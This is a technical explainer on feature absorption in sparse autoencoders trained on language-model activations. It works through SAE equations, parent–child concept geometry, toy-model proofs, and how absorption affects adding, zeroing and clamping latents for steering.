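# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders and the steering of general concepts

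## What sparse autoencoders, hierarchical concepts and steering are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks down the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of tens of thousands or more. Researchers train SAEs because many of these directions match concepts that a person can name, such as a language, a famous bridge or the first letter of a word. They can also use these directions to steer the model, which means changing what it writes by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, while it runs.

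General concepts are harder to steer than specific ones. "Animal" covers dogs, cats and sharks, so steering on "animal" should affect all of them. But the sparse autoencoder (SAE) unit that seems to represent a general concept often fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, and the units for those specific cases carry the general concept's direction instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every language-model SAE they tested. How much it harms steering depends on the steering formula, which in turn depends on how an SAE works.

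### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model represents each token as a vector with $n$ entries, called the activation $a$. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. Models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Because of this overlap, single neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate the overlapping concepts.

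An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The vector $f$ has $m$ entries, with $m$ much larger than $n$, and $\hat a$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $a$. Each of the $m$ units is a latent. Latent $i$ owns one row of the encoder matrix, its encoder direction $e_i$, and one column of the decoder matrix, its decoder direction $d_i$. For a single latent the equations become

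$$f_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot a + b_i), \qquad \hat a = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, or a relative of it. A latent with $f_i > 0$ fires; the others contribute nothing to the sum. Training minimises a loss with two terms, which *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives in its common form:

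$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Training usually also fixes the length of the decoder directions $d_i$. Otherwise, halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$ would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

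Some SAEs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) used TopK SAEs for Meta's small model Llama 3.2 1B, in which 32 of about 131,000 latents could be active at once. A JumpReLU SAE passes an activation through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$ and otherwise outputs zero. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The usual measure of sparsity for any SAE design is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

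The encoder direction of a latent determines when it fires, and the decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction, so the two can differ. Suppose two features have unit directions $u$ and $v$ with $u \cdot v = 0.6$, and an activation contains only $u$. If the latent for $v$ also used $v$ as its encoder direction, its dot product with this activation would be 0.6 and it would fire even though $v$ is absent. A bias of −0.6 would prevent this, but it would also reduce the latent's value from 1 to 0.4 when only $v$ is present. The encoder direction $(v - 0.6u)/0.64$ avoids both problems, because its dot product is 0 with $u$ and 1 with $v$. The decoder direction must still be $v$, since that is the vector the latent has to reconstruct. The encoder and decoder directions then have a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) of 0.8. Some early SAEs used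 one matrix for both directions, so they could not differ. Separate matrices let a latent avoid firing on features that overlap with its own, but they also let it learn exceptions to its own concept, which makes absorption possible.

People usually name a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly, which they look up on a dashboard such as those on Neuronpedia. Those texts depend on the latent's encoder direction, but steering adds its decoder direction to the model's activations, so the label is only indirect evidence of what steering with the latent will do.

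Chanin and colleagues use "feature" for a concept that the model itself represents and "latent" for a unit of the SAE, which may or may not match a feature. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both; *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), for instance, calls the decoder columns the learned features. The distinction is useful when it is unclear whether a latent matches a feature. For example, latent 6510 in one Gemma Scope SAE, at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, fires on tokens that start with S. It detects such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. But it does not fire on "short", which the model can spell correctly, so the model has the feature but the latent tracks it incompletely.

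### Parent and child concepts

One concept is the parent of another, its child, if the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, any text that contains the word "short" contains a word that starts with S, and every dog is an animal. The reverse does not hold, since "snake" also starts with S and cats are animals too. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) expresses the relation through sets of tokens. If $\mathcal{Y}(w)$ is the set of tokens with attribute $w$, then $z$ is subordinate to $w$ when $\mathcal{Y}(z) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}(w)$.

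A concept can be both a parent and a child. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) treats "dog" as a child of "animal" and a parent of every breed. A concept can also have several parents of different kinds, as the word "dog" falls under both "animal" and "starts with D". Concepts that only tend to occur together are not parent and child. For example, many mammals live in houses, but neither "mammal" nor "lives in a house" implies the other.

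Spelling is easier to study than meaning. A script can list every token that starts with S without error, whereas the category "animal" has borderline members and includes words with other meanings. Chanin and colleagues used first letters in their language-model experiments, so the most exact measurements of absorption are of a kind of concept that few people want to steer.

### How a parent's direction relates to its children's

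Park and colleagues asked which direction in a model's representation space deserves to be called "animal". They worked at the very end of the model, where a vector $\ell$ for the text so far becomes a probability for each possible next token. Every token $y$ has a vector $g(y)$ of its own. The dot product $\ell \cdot g(y)$ is the token's logit, and the probability follows from it:

$$P(y \mid \ell) \propto \exp(\ell \cdot g(y))$$

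Before measuring any angles, they rescaled both sets of vectors with a whitening transformation, which gives the token vectors equal variance in all directions without changing any probability. They call the dot product in the rescaled space the causal inner product. It is meant to put concepts that can vary freely, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to, at right angles.

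They define a concept's direction by its effect on steering. A vector $\bar\ell_W$ represents the concept $W$ if adding any positive multiple of it, in any context, makes $W$ more probable without changing the probability of any concept that can vary independently of $W$. They found this too weak for hierarchies, so they also required that the vector not change the relative probabilities of the children of $W$. For example, moving along "animal" should not favour mammals over birds, because a direction that did so would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

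Two results follow. First, with a suitable choice of origin, $\bar\ell_{animal} \cdot g(y)$ has the same value $b > 0$ for every animal token and is zero for all other tokens. Adding $\alpha\,\bar\ell_{animal}$ thus raises the logits of "dog" and "cat" by the same amount, $\alpha b$. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, "cat" 0.1 and all non-animal tokens together 0.7, and that $\exp(\alpha b) = 7$. After steering, these probabilities become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The odds of an animal have grown sevenfold, and "dog" is still twice as likely as "cat".

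The second result concerns the difference between a child's vector and its parent's:

$$\bar\ell_{parent} \cdot (\bar\ell_{child} - \bar\ell_{parent}) = 0$$

The difference $\bar\ell_{dog} - \bar\ell_{animal}$ is the direction for being a dog rather than some other animal. The parent's direction must not affect that choice, so the two must be orthogonal. If $p$ is the parent's vector and $c$ is the remainder, the vector for "dog" is $p + c$ with $p \perp c$. Its dot product with the "animal" vector is therefore $\lVert p \rVert^2$, far from zero. Park and colleagues warned that SAE latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would thus point in strongly similar directions and might be hard to disentangle, while $p$ and the separate remainders would be cleanly separable. In the toy models of Chanin and colleagues, the child feature is $c$ alone and an input with both concepts present is the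 sum $p + c$, whereas Park and colleagues use the child's name for the sum.

They tested the theory on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by relations such as "a dog is a kind of animal". They estimated vectors for 593 of its noun concepts and 364 of its verb concepts in Gemma 2B, and repeated the noun tests in LLaMA-3 8B. When they fitted a concept's vector on 70 per cent of its words, the projections of the remaining words onto it were close to 1, as predicted, while those of random words were close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors, the projections of the remaining words also fell to about 0.

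The test most similar to steering added the difference between two parent concepts and measured how this changed the logit difference between pairs of tokens. The token pairs contrasted either the two parent concepts or child concepts. The figures below are means and standard deviations over token pairs in Gemma 2B.

| Parent contrast added | Change across the parents | Child contrast | Change across the children |
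|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The means agree well with the theory, but the spread also matters. A change of 5.13 in a logit difference multiplies the odds by about 170, and a change of 1.2 multiplies or divides them by about 3.3. Steering towards "animal" therefore leaves mammals and reptiles balanced on average, but the odds of one particular mammal over one particular reptile may still triple, so even a carefully fitted direction meets the definition only approximately.

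The right angle between $p$ and $c$ needed more careful controls, because random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine similarity between parent and remainder was close to 0. It was far from 0 when a randomly chosen concept replaced the parent, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. But shuffled token vectors also gave right angles. Park and colleagues traced this to the estimation method. A child's words are a subset of its parent's words, and this alone can make the estimates orthogonal. They then estimated each concept from a separate random 70 per cent of its words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The right angles remained with the real vectors but disappeared with the shuffled ones.

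The post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* challenges the result with further ablations, in which the same orthogonality appeared practically everywhere, including where it should not. The split-sample control partly answers this objection, since shuffled vectors fail it, but it does not show that only true hierarchies pass. Nava and Wyart (2026) offer an intermediate explanation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They assumed that words close together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, confirmed it, and derived a geometry that separates broad categories first and finer ones after. The pattern appeared in word2vec, a much simpler word-embedding method, and in the token vectors of Gemma 2B. On their account, the hierarchy is real and robust, and its right angles are an approximate by-product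 of word statistics. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) adds some support from outside WordNet, finding that the direction for the Germanic family is roughly orthogonal to the figure that its member languages form.

Two limits of the theory matter more for steering than the dispute does. First, it covers only the final layer, while steering usually takes place in the middle of a model, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of internal layers as an open question. Second, the right angles disappear under the ordinary Euclidean dot product, which SAE losses and most published cosine similarities use. The geometry is therefore best read as an account of what a general direction should do, and middle layers may not show it clearly.

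### What steering a general concept should do

The definition gives three criteria for steering a general concept. Steering must raise or lower all of the concept's children together, leave their relative odds unchanged, and do so for every child.

To state these more exactly, let $\Delta_i(x)$ be the change that an intervention makes to the logit of child $i$ in context $x$. All the $\Delta_i(x)$ should have the same sign and be about equal in every context $x$, whichever child the text is about. The requirement that this hold in every context comes from the words "in any context" in the definition and is easy to overlook. An intervention that suppresses "animal" has to take effect in a text about dogs just as it does in a text about cats.

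An intervention can meet one criterion and fail another. Steering toward "animal" might fill the output with dogs and make cats and sharks slightly more likely. Every child concept has then moved in the right direction, but the odds among them have shifted heavily, so the intervention mostly steered "dog". Suppression might remove the concept completely from nine out of ten children and leave the tenth untouched. The average effect is then 90 per cent, and only separate figures for each child show the gap. As with all steering, unrelated properties such as the language or fluency of the text should also stay the same.

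### Adding, zeroing and clamping a latent

The simplest way to steer with a latent is to add a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation:

$$a' = a + \alpha\, d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ promotes the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Andrylie and colleagues apply this at every token position and write the multiple as $\alpha f_i^{max}$, where $f_i^{max}$ is the latent's largest activation in their texts, so $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to that activation. Using latents that fire mainly on one language, they could shift the model's output towards that language. Adding requires only the vector $d_i$ from the SAE. The encoder does not have to run, and the amount added does not depend on the latent's activation on the current input.

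Zeroing and clamping do need the encoder. They pass the activation through the SAE, change one entry of $f$ and decode the result. The reconstruction $\hat a$ is never perfect, however, and handing it to the rest of the model would change the output even with no steering at all. The remedy is to record the reconstruction error and add it back afterwards:

$$\varepsilon = a - \hat a, \qquad a = b_{dec} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j + \varepsilon$$

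Clamping latent $i$ to a fixed value $v$ replaces $f_i$ with $v$ in this sum and keeps every other term. Subtracting the old sum from the new one gives

$$a' = a + (v - f_i)\, d_i$$

and zeroing is the case $v = 0$:

$$a' = a - f_i\, d_i$$

When the error term is included, $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the only parts of the SAE that affect the result. Without it, the model receives $\hat a + (v - f_i)\, d_i$, so a fair comparison needs a baseline run with the SAE inserted and nothing clamped.

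The formulas have very different effects when a latent is inactive. Suppose latent $i$ has an activation of 4 on one input and 0 on another. Adding $3d_i$ shifts the model's activations by $3d_i$ on both inputs. Clamping the latent to 10 adds $6d_i$ on the first and $10d_i$ on the second, so that the latent's contribution is the same on both. Zeroing the latent subtracts $4d_i$ on the first and changes nothing on the second. Zeroing removes only what the latent contributes to the reconstruction, so if the model represents the concept in some other way on that input, the concept stays. Subtracting a fixed multiple of $d_i$ does not depend on whether the latent is active, but on inputs where the concept is absent, it pushes the model's activations past neutral to the opposite side.

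### Directions computed without an SAE

A dense direction comes straight from labelled examples. The most common recipe is the difference in means. Collect a set $P$ of activations from texts where the concept is present and a set $N$ from texts where it is absent, and subtract the averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{a \in P} a \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{a \in N} a$$

This family includes Contrastive Activation Addition, the popular method that *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) uses to build steering vectors. Other dense directions are the weight vector of a probe (a linear classifier trained to detect the concept from activations) and the gradient direction, along which a chosen output changes fastest. Steering with any of them means adding $\alpha r$, just as with a decoder direction.

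If each animal's activation is $p + c_i$, as in the geometry above, and everything else averages out between the two sets, the difference in means $r$ equals $p$ plus the average of the remainders $c_i$ over the positive examples. If dogs are the only positive examples, $r = p + c_{dog}$, and adding it favours dogs over cats. If there are $k$ kinds of animal in equal numbers, and the remainders are orthogonal and equally long, the unwanted part of $r$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$ as long as a single remainder, or a tenth as long for a hundred kinds. Meeting the criterion on relative odds therefore requires a balanced set of examples. Park and colleagues found plain means too noisy for their own tests and used linear discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to directions in which members of a category differ.

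To suppress a concept with a dense direction, one can project it out of the activation. With $\hat r = r / \lVert r \rVert$, the formula is

$$a' = a - (\hat r \cdot a)\, \hat r$$

The result has no component along $r$. The same operation works on any vector, and Chanin and colleagues used it to remove a probe's "starts with S" direction from the decoder direction of a single latent. With both projection and zeroing, the amount removed varies with the input, but projection computes that amount from the activation itself, while zeroing uses $f_i$, which the encoder can set to zero. Projecting $p$ out of an activation $p + c$ leaves $c$, whatever any latent does. Zeroing a latent whose decoder direction is $p$ leaves $c$ only if that latent fires at full strength. Projection also removes anything other concepts contribute along the same direction, because it has no encoder to separate them.

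## Why a sparsity penalty folds a general concept into specific latents

When a text mentions a dog, an SAE with separate latents for "dog" and "animal" has to activate both. The "animal" latent adds no information, since every dog is an animal. If the decoder direction of the "dog" latent contains the "animal" direction, the "dog" latent alone gives the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. The "animal" latent must then stay off for dogs, an exception its encoder can learn. Chanin and colleagues found that training produces this arrangement in a toy model and proved that it lowers the loss.

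### The toy experiment

The experiment used artificial activations built from four known features, so that what the SAE learned could be compared with the truth. The features were perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of the features present, each with a magnitude of exactly 1. Feature 0, which later becomes the parent, was present in 25 per cent of inputs, and the other three in 5 per cent each. The SAE had four latents, one for each feature, and trained on 100 million inputs with a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.00003.

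When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent per feature. Chanin and colleagues then changed one thing: feature 1 could be present only when feature 0 was. It still appeared in 5 per cent of inputs, so it now accompanied a fifth of the parent's appearances. This is what the SAE learned:

| Latent | Fires when | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Parent (feature 0) | the parent is present and the child is absent | the parent's direction |
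| Child (feature 1) | the child is present | the sum of the parent's and the child's directions |
| Features 2 and 3, one latent each | its own feature is present | its own feature's direction |

The only remaining explanation for the absorption is that the child feature implies the parent. The features did not overlap, the SAE had a latent for each of them, and the same design had already solved the version with independent features.

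The absorbed parent latent is hard to recognise because its decoder direction exactly matches the parent feature, and every input that activates it contains that feature. The fault shows only on inputs that contain the feature but don't activate the latent, and a list of top-activating examples leaves these out.

In the independent version, the parent was present in only a quarter of the child's appearances, so a child latent that also added the parent's direction to the reconstruction would have done so wrongly in the other three quarters. This error never occurs when the child implies the parent.

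### Why absorption lowers the loss

The proof follows one parent and one child through a family of SAEs that runs from no absorption to full absorption. Let $p$ be the direction of the parent feature and $c$ that of the child (the paper writes $f_1$ and $f_2$), both of length one and at right angles. The parent latent has encoder direction $e_p$, decoder direction $d_p$ and activation $f_p$, and the child latent has $e_c$, $d_c$ and $f_c$. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

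$$e_p = p - \delta c, \qquad d_p = p, \qquad e_c = c, \qquad d_c = c + \delta p$$

Each latent matches its own feature at $\delta = 0$, and the directions match those in the toy experiment at $\delta = 1$. For any $\delta$ above zero, each latent's encoder and decoder directions differ, so an SAE that uses a single matrix for both could not take this form.

An input that contains only the parent is $a = p$. Since $p \cdot p = 1$ and $p \cdot c = 0$, the activations are $f_p = 1$ and $f_c = 0$, and the reconstruction is $p$. An input that contains both is $a = p + c$, which gives

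$$f_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((p - \delta c)\cdot(p + c)\big) = 1 - \delta, \qquad f_c = c \cdot (p + c) = 1$$

$$\hat a = (1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The child latent adds exactly the $\delta p$ that the parent latent leaves out. When neither feature is present, the input and its reconstruction are both zero. The child feature cannot occur without the parent.

The reconstruction is therefore perfect at every $\delta$, so an SAE with the true features and a fully absorbed one have the same reconstruction error. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering a single true feature. They also show that hierarchical concepts produce absorption patterns that are partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder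 alone cannot lower the training loss.

That leaves the sparsity penalty to decide. Let $P_{11}$ be the probability that parent and child are both present and $P_{10}$ the probability that the parent is present alone. The activations add up to $2 - \delta$ on the joint inputs and to 1 on the parent-only inputs, so the expected sparsity cost is

$$P_{11}(2 - \delta) + P_{10}$$

The slope of the sparsity cost in $\delta$ is $-P_{11}$, which is negative if the child ever occurs. In the toy experiment, $P_{11} = 0.05$ and $P_{10} = 0.20$, so the cost falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

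The error is zero for every $\delta$ in the family, so full absorption gives the lowest loss for any positive $\lambda$. In the toy experiment, the difference in total loss was only 0.05 × 0.00003, or 0.0000015, and training still ended in absorption. Weakening the penalty therefore does not remove the incentive for absorption as long as the implication holds without exception.

There is a gap in this calculation. The child's decoder direction $c + \delta p$ has length $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, up to 1.41, whereas SAE training usually holds all decoder directions at the same length. With $d_c$ scaled back to length one, the child latent must fire at $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ on joint inputs to write the same vector, and the cost becomes

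$$P_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right) + P_{10}$$

At $\delta = 1$ this is $0.05 \times 1.41 + 0.20 \approx 0.27$. The reduction shrinks from 17 per cent of the original penalty to 10 per cent, but the slope, $P_{11}(\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2} - 1)$, is still negative at every $\delta$, so the penalty still falls as $\delta$ increases.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes orthogonal features of fixed magnitude, a child feature that never appears without its parent, an SAE without biases, and other latents that handle all other features perfectly. It shows that raising $\delta$ lowers the loss within one family of SAEs. It does not rule out a better SAE outside that family, or show that training will reach the family's lowest-loss SAE.

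*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a proof from Lionel Levine's research agenda MAIS that full absorption is optimal for two features, a parent and a child. The best possible dictionary has one direction for the parent and one for the normalised sum of the parent and child directions. The proof assumes that every input receives its ideal sparse code, whereas a real SAE has to compute the code with a simple encoder.

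It is less certain that training reaches this solution. Plascencia trained SAEs with an L1 penalty (the sum of activations) and unit-length decoder directions on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of up to about eight features present at once. Across 200 training runs in ten settings, no SAE recovered the full set of features, and none contained a decoder direction that met the criterion for a blend of two features. This held even when every feature belonged to a parent–child pair. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but the median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest decoder direction was only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting, and the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing, and 3,300 further runs with the usual minibatch training produced no recoveries or blends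 either.

These runs are consistent with the proof, because specific latents can only take over cases from a general latent if the SAE has learned both, and here it mostly had not. But the runs do show a limit of the toy model, which explains why absorption happens in an SAE with recognisable latents but can't predict which SAEs will have them.

Some latents in language-model SAEs show the predicted pattern. Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma Scope SAE whose "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", while a latent for the word "short" does. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. In the toy model with full absorption, the same cosine similarity would be 0.71. An absorbing latent in a real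 SAE can therefore look almost unrelated to the parent concept, because most of its decoder direction represents other information about the word.

### Partial absorption

Features in a real model vary in strength, and rules such as "every X is a Y" often have exceptions. Chanin and colleagues added each of these complications to the toy model separately, varying the parent's magnitude around 1 in one version and letting the child appear without its parent 5 per cent of the time in the other. Both versions produced partial absorption, in which the parent latent still fires alongside the child, but too weakly. The table gives their sample inputs and the resulting activations.

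| Version | Parent magnitude | Child magnitude | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Parent varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Parent varies | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Parent varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Child sometimes alone | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

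The activations are consistent with decoder directions of length one. For an activation of 1.27 to reconstruct the child at full strength, the child latent's decoder direction needs a component of 1/1.27, or 0.79, along $c$. Its component along $p$ is then 0.62, so the latent also adds 1.27 × 0.62, or 0.78, of the parent. The parent latent supplies the remainder, which is 0.22 when the parent's magnitude is 1 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the magnitude is 0.75, the child latent adds slightly too much of the parent, and the parent latent stays at zero because activations cannot be negative.

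Absorption stops short of $\delta = 1$ here because the child latent writes parent and child in a fixed proportion and cannot follow changes in the parent's strength. If it always wrote the parent at 1, it would overshoot on every weaker input, and no latent could subtract the excess. The error stays small if the child latent writes somewhat less and the parent latent adds the rest. The sparsity penalty also stays low, since the two activations add up to 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents and 1.41 for full absorption.

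Exceptions to the rule work differently. On an input with the child alone, an absorbing latent writes a parent that is not there. In the proof's set-up this adds a squared error of $\delta^2$, so if such inputs have probability $P_{01}$, the total loss changes by

$$P_{01}\,\delta^2 - \lambda P_{11}\,\delta$$

$\delta^2$ is much smaller than $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, so a little absorption lowers the loss even if the child sometimes appears alone. The best amount of absorption grows with the penalty weight and shrinks as the child appears alone more often. In the table, the child latent writes about 0.32 of the parent when parent and child are both present, and about 0.29 when the parent is absent. At $\lambda$ = 0.00003 the formula predicts far less absorption than this, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

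A test that only checks whether the parent latent fires will miss partial absorption. In the second version, the parent latent fires on every joint input, but at two thirds of its proper strength.

### SAEs without an L1 penalty

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty in its loss and instead limits the number of active latents. Absorption helps it by leaving room within that limit for another feature. Chanin and colleagues tested this with a BatchTopK SAE, which applies the limit to a whole batch, so inputs may use different numbers of latents as long as the average is $k$. They used 12 orthogonal features. The parent was present in 40 per cent of inputs, the child in 60 per cent of those, and each of the other ten in 15 per cent of inputs, independently. The paper's text gives $k = 2$, although a figure caption gives 12. The SAE showed the same clear absorption pattern as before.

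Absorption probably appears here because it helps the SAE stay within its limit of two latents. On average, 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features are present. If the child latent also writes the parent, the SAE needs one fewer latent on 24 per cent of inputs. The average then falls to 1.90, which is within the limit, and the reconstruction improves. The experiment does not show whether absorption would also appear with a limit well above 2.14.

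JumpReLU SAEs, such as those in Gemma Scope, usually train with a penalty on the number of active latents. In the two-feature model, the average number stays at 0.30 for any $\delta$ below 1, because a weakly active latent counts as much as a strong one. It drops to 0.25 only when the parent latent switches off. This penalty therefore falls only when absorption is complete, whereas an L1 penalty falls with each small step towards it. In practice the difference is less sharp, because training has to replace the count with a smooth approximation.

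### How absorption differs from splitting and hedging

A general latent can go wrong in other ways that look similar from outside, and the differences lie in the encoder and decoder directions.

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a general one and together still cover the concept. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0 has separate latents for tokens that start with lowercase l and capital L, instead of a single latent for both. A classifier that uses both latents detects tokens that start with L much better than one that uses either alone. Chanin and colleagues treat absorption as a harmful form of splitting, in which one latent still appears to cover the concept but has arbitrary exceptions.

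The two-feature model shows how close feature splitting and absorption are. Suppose a parent has two children, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and one or the other is always present when the parent is, as with lowercase and capital letters. If both child latents absorb the parent, they write $p + c_1$ and $p + c_2$, so a separate parent latent is not needed for any input and the parent splits cleanly in two. If the parent also appears without either child, the parent latent remains for those cases but does not fire when a child with its own latent is present.

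Some of the literature uses "absorption" for something close to the opposite. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, mean by it that the specific latents disappear and a single direction for the whole family remains. In their model, an input with $k$ active children is the sum of $k$ vectors $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared direction, the $r_i$ are the children's own directions and $\alpha$ is their size. Each active latent costs $\lambda$. Writing every child costs $\lambda k$, while writing only the shared part costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

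$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two active children, the threshold is 0.5. With one active child, using the shared direction never gives a lower sparsity penalty. The children's vectors already contain $v$, so what Zhang and colleagues call child coding is what full absorption, in Chanin and colleagues' sense, would produce if it occurred for every child. Zhang and colleagues note that the two notions differ, so a threshold for child coding does not establish when absorption begins.

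Feature hedging has a different cause. It occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than features to represent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent feature present in 25 per cent of inputs and a child feature present in a fifth of those inputs, the same frequencies as in the absorption experiment. The latent mixed some of the child into the parent, when ideally it would represent the parent alone. In both the encoder and the decoder, its cosine similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent.

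A short calculation reproduces this. Suppose the latent has no bias and uses one direction of length one for both encoding and decoding, at an angle $\theta$ from $p$ towards $c$. The expected squared error is

$$0.30 - 0.20\cos^2\theta - 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

The average reconstruction error is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, at about 13 degrees, where the latent's component along $c$ is 0.24 times its component along $p$. Adding this small amount of the child every time the latent fires gives an error of 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a latent that points exactly along the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because the child appears only with the parent, so the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as a parent-only latent.

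Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When the two features were positively correlated, a single latent still mixed them at a low penalty, although a high penalty prevented this. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a higher penalty did not help. In both cases, adding a second latent let the SAE recover the true features. In the positively correlated case, the second feature appeared without the first 60 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in the experiment on partial absorption. Mild correlation is therefore harmless once there are enough latents, but a nearly exact implication can still cause absorption.

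| | Absorption | Splitting | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder of the general latent | contains a negative amount of the child, so the latent is silent or weak when the child is present | no general latent remains; each narrower latent fires on its own part | contains a positive amount of the child |
| Decoder of the general latent | the parent's direction, unchanged | each narrower latent writes the parent and its own distinguishing part | the parent's direction mixed with some of the child's |
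| The child's own latent | writes the child and the parent | is one of the narrower latents | does not exist |
| Effect of a wider SAE | more absorption | more splitting | less hedging |

The decoder row matters most for steering, because adding a latent uses only its decoder direction. Hedging mixes other features into the parent latent's decoder direction, while absorption does not. The last row shows why changing an SAE's width cannot fix both problems, which makes a better training method harder to find.

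Chanin and colleagues used the difference in the decoder to measure hedging in language-model SAEs. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond the movement expected from random directions and from further training without new latents. They attributed this extra movement to hedging, because a parent's decoder direction should not move if a new latent for its child only absorbs it. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but was still present at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which came to represent links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction represented the "rel" attribute, which web pages use for these and other links.

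An SAE for a large model has latents for some children of a general concept but not others, so one general latent can have both problems. An "animal" latent might not fire on dogs, which have their own latent, while its decoder direction is skewed towards rarer animals that have none. The toy model's clean decoder direction is therefore an ideal case, and how closely a real latent matches it depends on how many of the concept's children have their own latents.

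## What adding, zeroing and clamping an absorbed latent does

Absorption changes when the parent latent fires, but in the toy model it doesn't change that latent's decoder direction. Steering that uses only the decoder direction therefore works as well as it would without absorption, while steering that depends on the latent's activation gives the wrong result on inputs where a child latent fires in place of the parent.

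### One example worked through

Under full absorption ($\delta = 1$), the decoder directions are $d_p = p$ and $d_c = p + c$. An input with only the parent, $a = p$, gives the activations $f_p = 1$ and $f_c = 0$. An input with both parent and child, $a = p + c$, gives $f_p = 0$ and $f_c = 1$.

The table shows the results of putting these values into the steering formulas. These results are derived from the toy solution and are not published findings. The last column uses the joint input again, but for an SAE without absorption ($\delta = 0$), to show what each operation should do.

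| Operation | Parent alone, $p$ | Joint input, $p + c$ | Joint input without absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $2d_p$ | $3p$ | $3p + c$ | $3p + c$ |
| Add $2d_c$ | $3p + 2c$ | $3p + 3c$ | $p + 3c$ |
| Zero the parent latent | $0$ | $p + c$ | $c$ |
| Zero the child latent | $p$ | $0$ | $p$ |
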